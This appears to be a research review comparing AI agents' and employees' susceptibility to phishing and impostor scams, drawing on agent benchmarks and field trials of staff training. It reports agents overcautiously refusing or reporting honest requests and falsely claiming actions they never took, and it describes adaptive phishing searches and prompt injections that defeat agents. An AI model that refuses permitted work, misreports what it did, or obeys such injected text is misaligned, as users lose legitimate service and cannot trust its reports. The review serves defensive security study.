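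The user was the manipulator in this experiment, so it was a study of jailbreaks. Being someone's sister doesn't entitle a person to drug-making instructions, so any weight a model gave to the relationship was a mistake. An agent that handles email faces a harder problem, because who sent a message is often a good reason to do what it asks.

### Phishing emails adapted to the agent

*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested agents on that problem. Each agent acted as an inbox assistant and received one email at a time. It could report, archive or ignore the email, or unsubscribe, and any of these counted as detecting a phishing email. It could also reply, follow up, click a link or provide information. Clicking, providing information or drafting an unsafe reply counted as complying. The agents only chose actions and drafted replies, and no message reached a real mailbox.

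The researchers began with phishing emails from public collections, several of which date from 2005 to 2008. All six agents detected every email and complied with none. This result is a poor guide to how the agents would handle a current attacker, because the models may well have seen these emails or similar ones in training.

The researchers then adapted the attacks to each agent. One model wrote new emails, and another revised the first model's instructions over 25 rounds, keeping a revision only if the agent did worse. The emails had to look like plausible correspondence and could not include fake system commands or orders to ignore earlier instructions, so the attacks tested how agents respond to deception rather than whether they obey crude injections. The final batches contained 11 or 12 phishing emails each.

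| Agent | Adapted emails detected | Adapted emails complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0% | 83% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 17% | 58% |
| Grok-4.20 | 17% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% |

Gemini had a clean record until the researchers tested it on emails they had developed against other agents. It detected 64% of the emails developed against Qwen and complied with 18%. The researchers had missed these weaknesses when they searched against Gemini itself, so a failed search doesn't prove that an agent has no weaknesses.

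Sonnet 5 detected all of the roughly 70 phishing emails in the six batches, including those developed against the other agents. Only a dozen came from the search against Sonnet itself. An agent that missed 4% of such emails would still have about a 6% chance of catching 70 in a row. The 25 rounds of failed revision add some evidence of Sonnet 5's resistance. It's fair to conclude that it was much harder to fool than Qwen or Kimi, but not that it is immune.

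### Detection without discrimination

The way the benchmark counts detection also has a weakness. An agent that archived everything it received would detect 100% of phishing and comply with none of it, but would be useless as an assistant. The study therefore includes an overall score that also takes false alarms into account. Sonnet 5 scored 0.067 on the batch adapted to it, where zero is best. Given full detection and no compliance, that score is possible only if about half of the emails it set aside were harmless. Since each batch was roughly half harmless, Sonnet 5 seems to have set aside nearly everything.

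Archiving a harmless email isn't necessarily wrong, because a good assistant may archive a routine status update. Reporting one is a clearer error, and some of the most resistant agents made it often. In a further test on nine other agents, GPT-5.6 detected all 11 phishing emails in one batch but also reported 5 of the 9 harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 also detected all 11 and reported 4 of the 9. A company that relied on either agent in this form would be safer from phishing but would lose harmless mail. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument implies this tradeoff when an agent doesn't have enough evidence to tell harmful emails from harmless ones. These agents probably did have enough, since Claude Haiku 4.5 detected all the phishing in the same batch and reported only one harmless email.

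### Requests that look like existing work

Tan and colleagues also had a model label which of Cialdini's original six principles each email used. They compared these labels with the outcomes of 180 evaluations, in which agents missed 51 phishing emails and complied with 21. They measured the association using φ, a correlation for yes-or-no variables that runs from −1 to 1.

Commitment correlated with missed detection (φ = 0.24) and, more weakly, with compliance (0.14). In these emails, commitment usually meant presenting a request as the next step in work already under way. Liking also correlated with missed detection (0.19) but had almost no relation to compliance. Urgency (−0.20) and authority (−0.15) correlated negatively with missed detection.

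All of these associations are weak, and the one for authority is barely statistically significant. They may also partly reflect differences between agents. If a search against an easily fooled agent settled on requests framed as continuing existing work, the agent's mistakes would look like an effect of that framing, even if other framings would have fooled it as often.

A small experiment provides firmer evidence. Researchers took instructions for writing phishing emails that presented requests as a continuation of existing work, then removed that framing or replaced it with authority and urgency. GPT-5.4 detected 25% of the original emails, 58% of those without the framing and 100% of those with authority and urgency. Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 67%, 92% and 100%, respectively, and neither agent complied with any of the emails that used authority and urgency. Each percentage is based on only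 about a dozen emails, and the researchers added authority and urgency together, so we can't tell which of them alerted the agents.

Radware's employee-data email partly fits this pattern because it was also disguised as a follow-up to existing work. But it succeeded more often once the researchers added urgency, so urgency does not always reveal an attack.

### Why authority helped in one study and hurt in the other

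Meincke and colleagues found that authority raised compliance by 10 points, while Tan and colleagues found that it was associated with detection. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two teams meant different things by authority. Meincke's team changed who made a request and kept most of the rest fixed. Tan's team scored whole emails for signs of authority, and even a modest job title counted. One email that fooled Kimi was signed by a "Senior Integration Architect" and scored 0.60 out of 1 for authority.

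The models also had different jobs. A chatbot that answers a chemistry question has little reason to treat a famous name as a sign of fraud. For an inbox assistant, an urgent demand from an important person is the standard example of phishing, and models' training text must contain thousands of warnings about such messages. Authority can make a request seem more legitimate but also make the message seem more suspicious, and which effect is stronger probably depends on what the model is checking for.

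How well the attacker hides the pressure probably matters most. Dolan's interview describes models that start resisting a tactic once they recognise it, and the same seems to have happened with the authority-and-urgency emails. On this reading, both studies found that obvious pressure fails and subtle pressure often succeeds, although neither tested this directly by making the same authority more or less obvious. If this reading is right, a company that tests its agent with urgent demands from a fake chief executive will overestimate how well the agent resists manipulation.

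### Where models resemble people, and where they don't

People, too, seem to be easier to fool when nothing looks unusual. An inconspicuous copy of a bank's website fooled 20 of 22 participants, while the version full of warnings fooled far fewer. A friend's name worked on students much as a reference to a shared project worked on agents, by making the request seem part of an existing relationship. All the participants in Dhamija et al.'s study said they regularly clicked on links from friends and colleagues.

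A less expected difference is in how detection relates to compliance. Many of Hofling's nurses saw that the dose was too high and were ready to give it anyway. GPT-5.4, by contrast, failed to detect 6 of the 11 emails adapted to it but complied with only one. An agent can treat a fraudulent email as ordinary correspondence and still not hand over the requested password. Compliance matters more than detection for assessing harm, so an employer who measures only how well staff or agents spot phishing will get a misleading picture of both.

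Susceptibility to one kind of persuasion also seems to be a poor predictor of susceptibility to another. In Meincke's experiment, persuasion raised compliance in both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini. But of the 82 phishing emails that Tan and colleagues gave each model, Haiku missed 2 and complied with 6, while GPT-5 mini missed 50 and complied with 25. One would expect differences this large if training can correct persuadability, but they don't establish that it can, because the researchers did not examine how developers had trained the models, and a general reluctance to act would also produce a low compliance rate.

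Attackers can also rehearse against a copy of an agent, which keeps no memory of the attempts, and send the target only the version that worked. They can rarely do this with people. An employee who received 25 drafts of the same request would remember the earlier ones and probably call the security team. The students at Indiana each got an email that nobody had tested on them first.

The 72% of students who gave up a password isn't directly comparable to the 83% of emails that Qwen complied with. The students were using their real accounts and didn't know they were being tested, while Qwen was choosing from a list of actions in response to emails designed to defeat it. None of these experiments put people and agents through the same test. Meincke's team tested only models, Tan and colleagues recruited no human participants, and the human experiments took place long before the agents existed.

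A fair comparison would give employees and agents the same inbox, instructions and power to act. It would count honest requests refused as well as dishonest ones accepted, and it would let both groups adapt over several messages, as the tests with persistent impostors do. It would also give both groups someone to consult besides the sender. Rank and Jacobson's nurses could talk to colleagues before giving a drug, whereas the agents in *AgentPhishing* could question only the person who had sent the email.

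## Simulated tasks in which agents meet impostors and scams

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that, like employees, could check a strange request by phoning the person it supposedly came from. Each agent worked as a personal assistant to a fictional user and had more than 30 simulated apps, including versions of Alipay, WeChat, PayPal and Zelle. It could also search the web, call the user's relatives and open a password manager. An impostor wrote to the agent, sometimes for 40 rounds, and tried to get money or login details.

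GPT-5.4 played every impostor, following plans that the researchers wrote with advice from anti-fraud specialists. The impostor could only send messages from outside and couldn't change the agent's system prompt or its tools' output, so the user could lose something only if the agent paid or gave something away. In one task, the impostor poses as the user's mother, says the father is in hospital, and asks for a little money for parking and food before moving on to larger bills. The agent can check such a story because all the apps draw on one profile of the user's life.

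Half of the 320 tasks are in Chinese and half in English. They cover eight areas, including payments, travel and work, at four levels of difficulty. At the two easier levels, the impostor knows little about the user, and relatives answer the phone and truthfully deny the story. At the third level, the impostor knows private details such as medical history, and nobody answers. At the hardest level, accomplices answer and confirm the lie.

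The researchers measured what the user lost, how many of the checkable claims the agent checked, how soon it recognised the attack, how often attacks succeeded, and how often the agent claimed to have done something it had not done. A language model judged recognition and false claims, and its judgements agreed well with human annotators' judgements. The other three measures come from the software's logs.

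### How often the agents gave in

On the Chinese tasks, the attack success rate ranged from 16.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 to 84.3% for Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. The table lists eight of the 11 models. Its last column comes from separate tasks in which real contacts made reasonable requests.

| Agent | Attack success, Chinese | Attack success, English | Claims checked, Chinese | False claims of action, Chinese | Honest requests refused, Chinese |
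|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | not tested | 13.8% | 54 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 9.5% | 64 | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 40.6% | 17.9% | 195 | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 38.8% | 11.5% | 287 | 5.0% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 53.7% | 15.3% | 187 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 72.5% | 31.6% | 246 | 5.0% |
| Seed-2.0 | 79.4% | 94.4% | 13.8% | 227 | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 90.0% | 9.9% | 120 | 0% |

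The top two models, GPT-6 and GPT-5.4, are only two conversations apart out of 160, so their order means little. The gap between them and Qwen3-8B is far too large to be chance. Qwen3-8B lost an average of ¥3,536 per task, compared with ¥67 for GPT-6.

A model's resistance to attacks in Chinese did not reliably predict its resistance in English. GPT-5.4 did far better than Gemini 3.1 in Chinese but slightly worse in English. Attacks set in the workplace succeeded 31.7% of the time in Chinese and 65.0% in English. The Chinese and English tasks involve different people and customs, so language itself may not be the cause of these differences.

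GPT-5.4's rate was low partly because it also refused honest people. It refused 45% of the honest Chinese requests and completed only 27.5%. GPT-6 was not tested on these tasks, so its low rate could have the same explanation.

Impostors often succeeded by starting with small requests. He et al. describe agents that paid a trivial fee, then judged each larger request on its own and never noticed the growing total. In a related experiment, *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) tested a very small model, Qwen3-4B, that had agreed to help another agent with a limited job. The other agent later pressed for a step the user had not authorised. Qwen3-4B tried to take that step in 43.3% of cases, and reminding it of the agreement raised this to 96.7%.

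### Checks the agents skipped and actions they made up

Even the ordinary system prompt in SEA required agents to verify suspicious requests through an independent channel before acting. In the Chinese tasks, they verified on average about 14.5% of the claims they could have checked, and no model verified as many as a third. A deployer who had given the same instruction would have had reason to think it was enough.

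Agents that checked more did not have fewer losses. DeepSeek-v4 checked the most and still gave in to three-quarters of the attacks. In one conversation at the hardest level, it tried all five available channels, each one confirmed the lie, and it sent $6,550 in six payments. A human assistant who got the same answer from five sources would probably have paid too, so it's hard to call the agent gullible.

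Successful attacks became much more common at the third level, where nobody answers the phone. He and colleagues conclude that open channels are the main defence. They may be right, but the impostor at that level also knows more about the user and makes five to eight requests instead of one to three. Agents seldom used the channels when they were open, so closing them probably explains only part of the rise.

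Many agents also reported things they had not done. Some said they had already called the police when they had called nobody. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 such claims in 160 conversations. These claims can make an agent look safer than it is, because an agent that falsely tells an impostor it has sent the money counts as having resisted, even though its user can't rely on what it says.

### What a stricter system prompt changed

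The researchers gave two of the models five more rules, such as never to enter a password on an outside page and never to skip a check because a request is urgent. They also ran every task a second time with direct orders to the agent inside the impostor's messages, which made the messages prompt injections as well as lies. The table shows the attack success rate without and with the five rules.

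| Agent and language | Deception alone | Deception with prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Chinese | 18.1% → 0.6% | 68.8% → 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4, English | 43.1% → 16.3% | 72.5% → 70.6% |
| GLM-5, Chinese | 61.8% → 36.9% | 56.2% → 50.0% |
| GLM-5, English | 53.7% → 35.0% | 23.8% → 21.3% |

The rules helped a good deal against deception alone, and only one of 160 Chinese-language attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded. When the messages also contained injected instructions, almost half of the Chinese-language attacks succeeded despite the rules, and the rules made almost no difference in English. A deployer who had tested the prompt only against ordinary lies would have greatly overestimated how well it protected the agent.

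Injection hurt some models, but it cut the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 in Chinese from 35.0% to 15.6%. In the view of He and colleagues, the injected orders made the model more cautious. They conclude that resisting lies and resisting injected orders are separate skills, and the table supports this.

The rules also caused problems. Under them, GPT-5.4 refused 55% of honest Chinese requests. GLM-5 completed 90% of honest requests and checked first in most cases, but the number of times it falsely claimed to have acted while under attack rose from 187 to 221. GPT-5.4 almost never paid an impostor under these rules, but it recognized the attack no sooner than Qwen3-8B by the recognition measure. It seems to have refused without recognizing the fraud.

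*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) varied the deployer's wording much more widely. Eleven models each judged 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing, under each of ten system prompts. The models had no tools and decided only whether to go ahead with the link in the email. GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of the phishing emails when its prompt put security first, but 97% when the prompt made it an executive assistant to a busy boss, with instructions not to waste time on excessive verification.

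Plenty of companies would write something like that second prompt for an office assistant. The 11 models let through an average of 55% of phishing emails with it, compared with 7% with the security prompt. But with the security prompt they also blocked 57% of legitimate emails, which would make an assistant useless in most offices.

Litvak gave the models a narrower rule, which was to rely mainly on whether the sender's address matched the link's address. GPT-4o-mini then caught 93.7% of phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of legitimate ones, but it caught only 30.1% of the 73 phishing emails in which the two addresses matched. An attacker could therefore satisfy the deployer's rule by making the addresses match. The model also blocked 72 of 100 extra legitimate emails whose links led to another company's site, as links to shared documents often do.

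A revised prompt let the models block an email even when the addresses matched, if something else looked wrong. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini blocked 8.2% of legitimate emails and Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 67.6%. The effect of a system prompt therefore depends heavily on the model.

1Password, which makes a password manager, reports a more encouraging result from its own benchmark, SCAM. The benchmark gives agents office tasks in which they open emails, follow links, fetch stored passwords and fill in login forms. Six models had safety scores from 35% to 92%, and each made at least one critical failure, meaning an action that would have leaked a password, lost money or compromised a system. Giving the models a 1,200-word document on how to think about threats cut total critical failures from 65 to 2. 1Password wrote both the tests and the document, so the document may suit these tests unusually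 well.

### Deceptive websites and newer models

A web page can mislead an agent without addressing it directly. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) calls this AgentBait. In one example, a customer survey with a prize draw asks for a bank card number. Wu, Hong and colleagues tested five open-source programs for running web agents, all using GPT-4o, on 500 tasks. The pages got the agents to do something harmful 67.5% of the time.

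Fake official sources and requests that looked like the next step of the task each worked about 76% of the time, and urgency worked 63% of the time. With the model held constant, the attacks' success rate varied modestly across the five programs, from 62.6% to 72.0%, even though some programs had built-in warnings.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models do better on comparable tasks. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites in 26 languages, including fake shops, investment schemes and rental listings. The agents had ordinary errands to run on these sites, and each site showed a sign of the fraud before the last step. GPT-5.6 Luna went through with 11% of the scams, Claude Haiku 5.5 with 18% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 35%. All six models tested completed at least 94% of similar errands on legitimate sites, so they weren't refusing everything.

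The agents went ahead with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Developers have probably trained them much harder to protect secrets than to protect money.

Little of this happened because the agents couldn't recognize scams. When asked directly whether a site was a scam, they correctly identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had fooled them. Jason Meller of 1Password likewise says in Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials* that every leading model can spot a phishing page when asked. In 45% of the ScamWorld runs where an agent fell for a scam, it had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent paid a site's 200-rouble fee after noting that the fee was for releasing a bonus of 100 roubles.

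*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested twelve models, including the strongest current ones, on buying data from simulated sellers, some of whom charged twice or quoted more than the listed price. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each passed 79 of 80 payment tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks built around dishonest sellers, while the cheaper GPT-6 Luna passed two. When sellers asked for a second payment for data the model already had, Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine times and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times.

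These sellers used a few fixed tricks that a buyer can catch by reading its own receipts, which is much easier than seeing through a patient impostor. Chen and colleagues also work for the company whose service connected the models. Still, the results make it hard to argue that agents in general can't be trusted with a purchase.

### Whether the user's own words matter

Better wording from the employee would probably not have helped much in the employee-data email case, but users had more influence in the web tests. Wu, Liu and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request, saying that some websites may be scams and asking the agent to check before paying or sharing details. Across three models, this reduced the share of scams that succeeded by 24 percentage points and the share of legitimate errands completed by three points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible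 had almost no effect.

A user can also forbid an action outright. In the AgentBait tests, the pages succeeded 72% to 75% of the time when the user's task left the harmful step open, and 53% to 55% of the time when the task ruled it out. The ban helped, but GPT-4o still ignored it more often than not. The newer models might well have obeyed it, though nobody has run the two tests on the same agent.

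In tests for *AutoDojo* (2026), defences against prompt injection worked less well the more a user's request left for outside content to determine. A request to change an address to a stated one leaves nothing open. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the file determines the amount and the payee. If the user asks it to do everything on an online to-do list, the list also determines which actions it takes. Many people want an agent for this last kind of job.

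Even a careful request can backfire. In 317 of the 354 cases where an agent in ScamWorld voiced a concern but went ahead anyway, it gave the user's request as its reason. Some agents read a spending limit as approval of any unexpected fee below it. On 105 tasks, different models raised the same main concern but made opposite decisions, so a user could not have predicted from the request's wording alone how an agent would interpret it.

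Litvak compared the two layers of wording on two Gemini models. On average, a security-minded system prompt raised detection of phishing by 32 and 37 points, and a security-minded instruction with each email raised it by 1 and 11 points. But the effect of the per-email instruction depended on the system prompt. It raised detection by 15 and 26 points under a neutral system prompt and lowered it under a security-minded one. A user's caution therefore seems to help most when the deployer's system prompt doesn't already call for caution.

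That also weakens the case for blaming a user who left out the warning. A deployer can add it once for all users and is far more likely to know that it works.

### Simulated attackers and absent people

One model, GPT-5.4, played every impostor in SEA, including those that attacked GPT-5.4 itself. A different attacker could change the rates and the ranking. The results also depended heavily on the plans. Those written by people succeeded against Qwen3-8B 84.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the best set written by a model. The impostor also gave up after five refusals in a row, which favours an agent that refuses flatly over one that asks questions.

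No real money moved in SEA, AgentBait or ScamWorld. The purchases in Agent Money Benchmark were real, but a typical one cost a fraction of a cent. Agents may behave differently when they can tell nothing is at stake. The failed attempt to make payments sound real in ScamWorld is slight evidence against that worry, though the agents may not have believed it.

None of these studies gave people the same tasks as the agents. Litvak compares GPT-4o-mini's 97% with the 9% to 20% of people who fall for phishing in controlled simulations, but the human figures come from other studies with different emails, and the model's instructions discouraged it from checking. Without a matched human group, nobody can say whether a human assistant would have resisted longer than GPT-6 against an impostor who posed as a frightened mother and quoted a medical history. The agents in SEA also lacked the human supervision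 they would have in many real jobs.

### Dividing responsibility by what changed the result

These figures are useful for deciding where to spend effort, but they can't measure how much blame developers, deployers and users each bear. Eleven models faced the same impostors with the same instructions, and their failure rates differed by 67 points, which suggests that developers can make a large difference. Deployers can too, since five extra rules cut GPT-5.4's failure rate from 18.1% to 0.6%. In ScamWorld, a sentence from the user lowered the failure rate by 24 points.

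One obstacle is that the share of the improvement credited to the model depends on the order in which changes are made. Suppose a company runs GLM-5 with the ordinary prompt, and 61.8% of the Chinese attacks succeed. If it switches to GPT-5.4 and then adds the five rules, the rate falls to 18.1% and then to 0.6%, so the change of model accounts for 43.7 points of the 61.2-point drop, or 71%. If it adds the rules first, the rate falls to 36.9% and then to 0.6%, so the change of model accounts for only 36.3 points, or 59%. The data don't show that either order is more correct.

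With prompt injection, the developer's contribution can help or harm depending on what the deployer has already done. Switching from GLM-5 to GPT-5.4 raises the rate from 56.2% to 68.8% under the ordinary prompt, but lowers it from 50.0% to 45.0% once the rules are in place.

The shares also depend on what the researchers chose to vary. If He and colleagues had tested only GPT-6 and GPT-5.4, the developers would seem to make almost no difference. Litvak's prompts range from nearly paranoid to nearly negligent, and such a wide range makes the deployer look powerful. Because the attacker is present in every conversation, this kind of calculation gives the attacker no share, even though there would be no loss without one.

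Developers aren't wholly responsible for the differences between models. Anthropic makes both Opus 5.5, which never paid twice, and Sonnet 5.5, which always did, and OpenAI makes both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna. A business that picks the cheaper model to handle its payments is responsible for that choice, though it can choose well only if the developer tells it how the models differ.

Blame also depends on how many legitimate requests prevention would have blocked. The five rules would have stopped nearly every Chinese attack on GPT-5.4 that didn't use injection, but they also made the agent refuse more than half of the honest requests. A deployer that left them out because its customers needed their bills paid may have made a reasonable decision.

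## Field trials of anti-phishing training for employees

Employers have been trying for about twenty years to train staff to recognize deception, and a few have let researchers measure the results. They usually use phishing simulations, in which the employer, or a company it hires, sends staff a harmless imitation of a phishing email. Software records who clicks on the link, who then enters a password and who reports the message. Many employers combine this with embedded training, which shows only the staff who click a page that reveals the test and explains how to spot the next phishing email.

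The click rate is the share of delivered emails whose recipients clicked. It overstates the harm, because some people click to check whether a site is genuine and then leave. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, report that faculty and staff at a large American university clicked on 12.5% of simulated phishing emails, but submitted login details only 3.0% of the time when an email asked for them. Some email systems also open links to inspect them, which can be counted as clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, had to discard clicks from Microsoft's machines.

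### Early trials with volunteers

Ponnurangam Kumaraguru and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an early form of embedded training called PhishGuru. In one of their laboratory studies, 28 people judged websites before and after a 15-minute break. Those who spent the break reading about phishing got better at spotting fakes, though they also rejected more genuine sites. Blair, Cranor and Kumaraguru (2009), in *Results from “Help Us Protect the Carnegie Mellon Community from Identity Theft”*, concluded that people could learn from such material, "if only we could get them to read them". Embedded training was meant to present the material when people might read it.

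In a first field test, at a Portuguese company, employees did better two days after the lesson than before it, and their performance had not dropped significantly after seven days. The results were encouraging, but Ho and colleagues point out that the test had no untrained group for comparison.

The Carnegie Mellon trial had a control group. The researchers invited all students, faculty and staff, and 515 people volunteered. Over 28 days, they received seven simulated phishing emails and three genuine ones from the university's security office. Among the 343 who were due to see a lesson if they clicked, the click rate on the phishing emails fell from 48.4% on the first day to 24.5% on the last. In the control group of 172, it fell from 52.3% to 44.2%. The training seems to have lowered the rate by about 16 percentage points, and trained people clicked on the genuine emails about as often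 as the control group.

The effect is large, and the control group makes it credible for these participants. But they had all volunteered for a study about identity theft, so they were probably more willing to read a lesson than an employee busy with email would be. The follow-up lasted only four weeks. PhishGuru also became a commercial product, through a company that Cranor and two other Carnegie Mellon professors co-founded.

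### Fifteen months at a large company

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, tested embedded training on people who had not volunteered. The ETH Zurich researchers worked with a company that employed more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent 14,733 randomly chosen employees eight simulated phishing emails each. Half of them, also chosen at random, were shown a lesson if they fell for an email, though they didn't have to read it or finish its quizzes. The other half were shown no lesson.

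The employees with access to lessons did worse, clicking 3,593 times compared with 3,087 in the other half. They also took 27% more dangerous actions, such as entering a password or enabling macros (small programs inside a document) in an attachment. The gap came from people who fell for more than one email. An effect of the lesson should appear in this group, because employees could see the lesson only after their first mistake.

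Lain and colleagues suspected that the lesson had given people a false sense of security. In a survey after the trial, 43% of those who remembered the page agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 of the 1,000 people surveyed gave complete answers, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. The evidence that the lesson did harm is much stronger, though it applies only to this kind of optional lesson.

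Two other measures in the same trial worked well. One was a short warning above the email saying that it looked suspicious. The one-third of employees who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times, while the one-third who saw short warnings clicked 1,427 times. A longer warning that listed the reasons for suspicion did not work significantly better. These figures may somewhat overstate the benefit of warnings, because the company put them only on its own test emails, and some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test.

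The other was a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of reports of the simulated emails arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Employees' reports were correct about 68% of the time, and they kept reporting throughout the 15 months. In the last five months, their reports led the researchers to 252 real phishing campaigns totaling 28,830 emails. An automatic filter checked the reports first and left the IT department with about one and a half emails a day to examine by hand. Unlike training, reporting works even if most employees are fooled or don't notice, as long as a few report the email quickly.

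### Ten lures at UC San Diego Health

The trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, was bigger and tested several kinds of training. Ho and colleagues analysed data on 19,789 employees, each of whom received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. The hospital used ten different emails, or lures, in varying order, and randomly divided the employees into five groups. A control group saw only an error page after clicking. The other four groups saw a page of advice or an interactive exercise, either generic or adapted to the email they had just fallen for.

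The lessons helped only slightly. After allowing for the differences between lures, trained employees had 9.5% lower odds of clicking, and their click rates averaged 1.7 percentage points lower. Suppose an attacker emails 20 employees, and each has a 14% chance of clicking without training and a 12.3% chance with it. If their decisions are independent, training lowers the chance that at least one clicks from about 95% to about 93%.

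The lures made far more difference than the lessons, as seven of the ten show:

| Subject of the email | Click rate, control group | Click rates, four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Login problem | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.7% to 7.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
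| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9% to 27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

Training cut clicks on the login email by about two-thirds, but few people clicked on that email even without training. On the vacation email, the trained groups did about as well as the control group. An employer could raise or lower its click rate by almost 30 percentage points by switching lures. This variation also weakens comparisons between people and AI agents, such as Litvak's, because no single figure describes how often people fall for phishing.

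Few employees spent much time on the lessons. Depending on the version, between 37% and 51% of visits to the training page ended immediately. According to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, three-quarters of users spent a minute or less on the page. Employees completed 24% of the lessons they were shown. Many saw no lesson because only about 10% of staff clicked a phishing link in a typical month.

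People who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who were shown one but didn't finish it. The lesson may have taught them something, or careful people may be more likely to finish lessons. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because people who finished a page of plain advice had no such advantage. But finishing the interactive lesson meant answering every question, while finishing the page meant reaching a button at the bottom, so the two groups of finishers may have been different kinds of people. The trial can't show which explanation is right, because employees chose whether to finish.

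### A reminder or a lesson

If most employees close the training page, any benefit from embedded training may come from learning that they have just been fooled. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to separate the effect of this reminder from that of the lesson. They followed 4,554 employees of a Swiss company who received three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. Some employees who failed a test saw the usual lesson. Others received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. Employees in a control group never found out that they had failed.

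Among those who fell for at least one email, 7.9% of the control group fell for all three, compared with 0.7% of those who saw the lesson and 1.5% of those who got the warning. These percentages represent about ten, one and two people, so the difference between the lesson and the warning is not meaningful. The warning did significantly better than the lesson at reducing clicks. The content of the lesson therefore seems to have added little, although the threat of compulsory training may have had an effect beyond that of the reminder.

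Interviews with 25 of the employees fit this reading. Most who had seen the lesson had not read it, and the few who had read it already knew the advice but had still fallen for the emails. They blamed the number of messages and the pressure to move on to the next one. Lain and colleagues conclude that the problem is attention, which would explain why teaching people more about phishing helps so little. It might also explain why training seemed to help in this trial and to harm in the earlier one. In this trial the emails came about two weeks apart, but the earlier company spread eight over 15 months, so a reminder may well have worn off before the next email arrived.

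In a 2024 meta-analysis of 69 studies, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, Leiden University researchers also found that training clearly improved knowledge and attitudes but changed behaviour only minimally.

### The case for better training

Dawkins and Haney (2026), in *Beyond the Click*, call the value of phishing simulations a "hotly-debated topic" among experts. Companies that sell training report that their customers' staff improve over time, though Lain and colleagues noted in 2021 that the vendors' joint report included no controlled experiments. Defenders of training can reasonably object that employees in the trials barely looked at the lessons, that the lessons were badly designed, and that clicks are the wrong thing to count.

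Low engagement limited what the optional lessons could do. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, therefore studied compulsory ones. More than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies under one owner received over 13,000 simulated phishing emails during 2024, and anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before going back to work. The rate of successful attacks halved within six months. But the study had no untrained group, and the success rate of individual emails ranged from 0% to 36%, so the overall rate could have fallen because later emails were less convincing, even if nobody had learned anything. The employees also took an annual course and attended two awareness sessions that year, so the improvement can't be credited to the compulsory lessons alone.

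Trials with a better comparison are less favourable to training. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. The firm randomly assigned them to compulsory video lectures, the same lectures followed by interactive exercises, or no training until after the test. Each employee then received one simulated phishing email. Among trained employees, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of untrained employees, a difference that chance could easily produce.

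That paper's title overstates its evidence. The control group had only 462 people, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a reduction of about two points to an increase of more than three. That range includes the 1.7-point reduction at UC San Diego Health, but the trial makes an improvement close to Carnegie Mellon's 16 points unlikely.

UC San Diego Health also required employees to take a security course every year. Those who had taken it in the previous month clicked about as often as those who were overdue to repeat it. In the Swiss trial, requiring a lesson after a second failure brought no significant improvement, though few people reached that stage. These results suggest that compulsory training doesn't make people much harder to fool.

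A study of one university by Hydari and colleagues gives some support to the argument for better design. They analysed 192,840 simulated phishing emails sent to 19,341 people in 17 campaigns between 2016 and 2020. Clicking on one email and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking on the next by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, depending on the method of analysis. With the method that gave the higher figure, the increase almost disappeared when the lesson explained the emotions or mental shortcuts that the email had exploited and encouraged people to report suspicious emails.

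This result is promising, but the lesson designs were not randomly assigned. Each campaign had its own lure and its own lesson, and the pages about emotions and shortcuts only followed emails that appealed to curiosity, so the lure could account for part of the design's apparent effect. The analysis also can't show that the lessons made people worse at avoiding phishing, because everyone who clicked saw one. Clicking without coming to harm may itself have taught people that clicking is safe.

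Even a well-designed lesson may help only a little. If the whole benefit of finishing an interactive lesson at UC San Diego Health were real and every employee got it, a lure that now fools 30% of staff would still fool about 26%.

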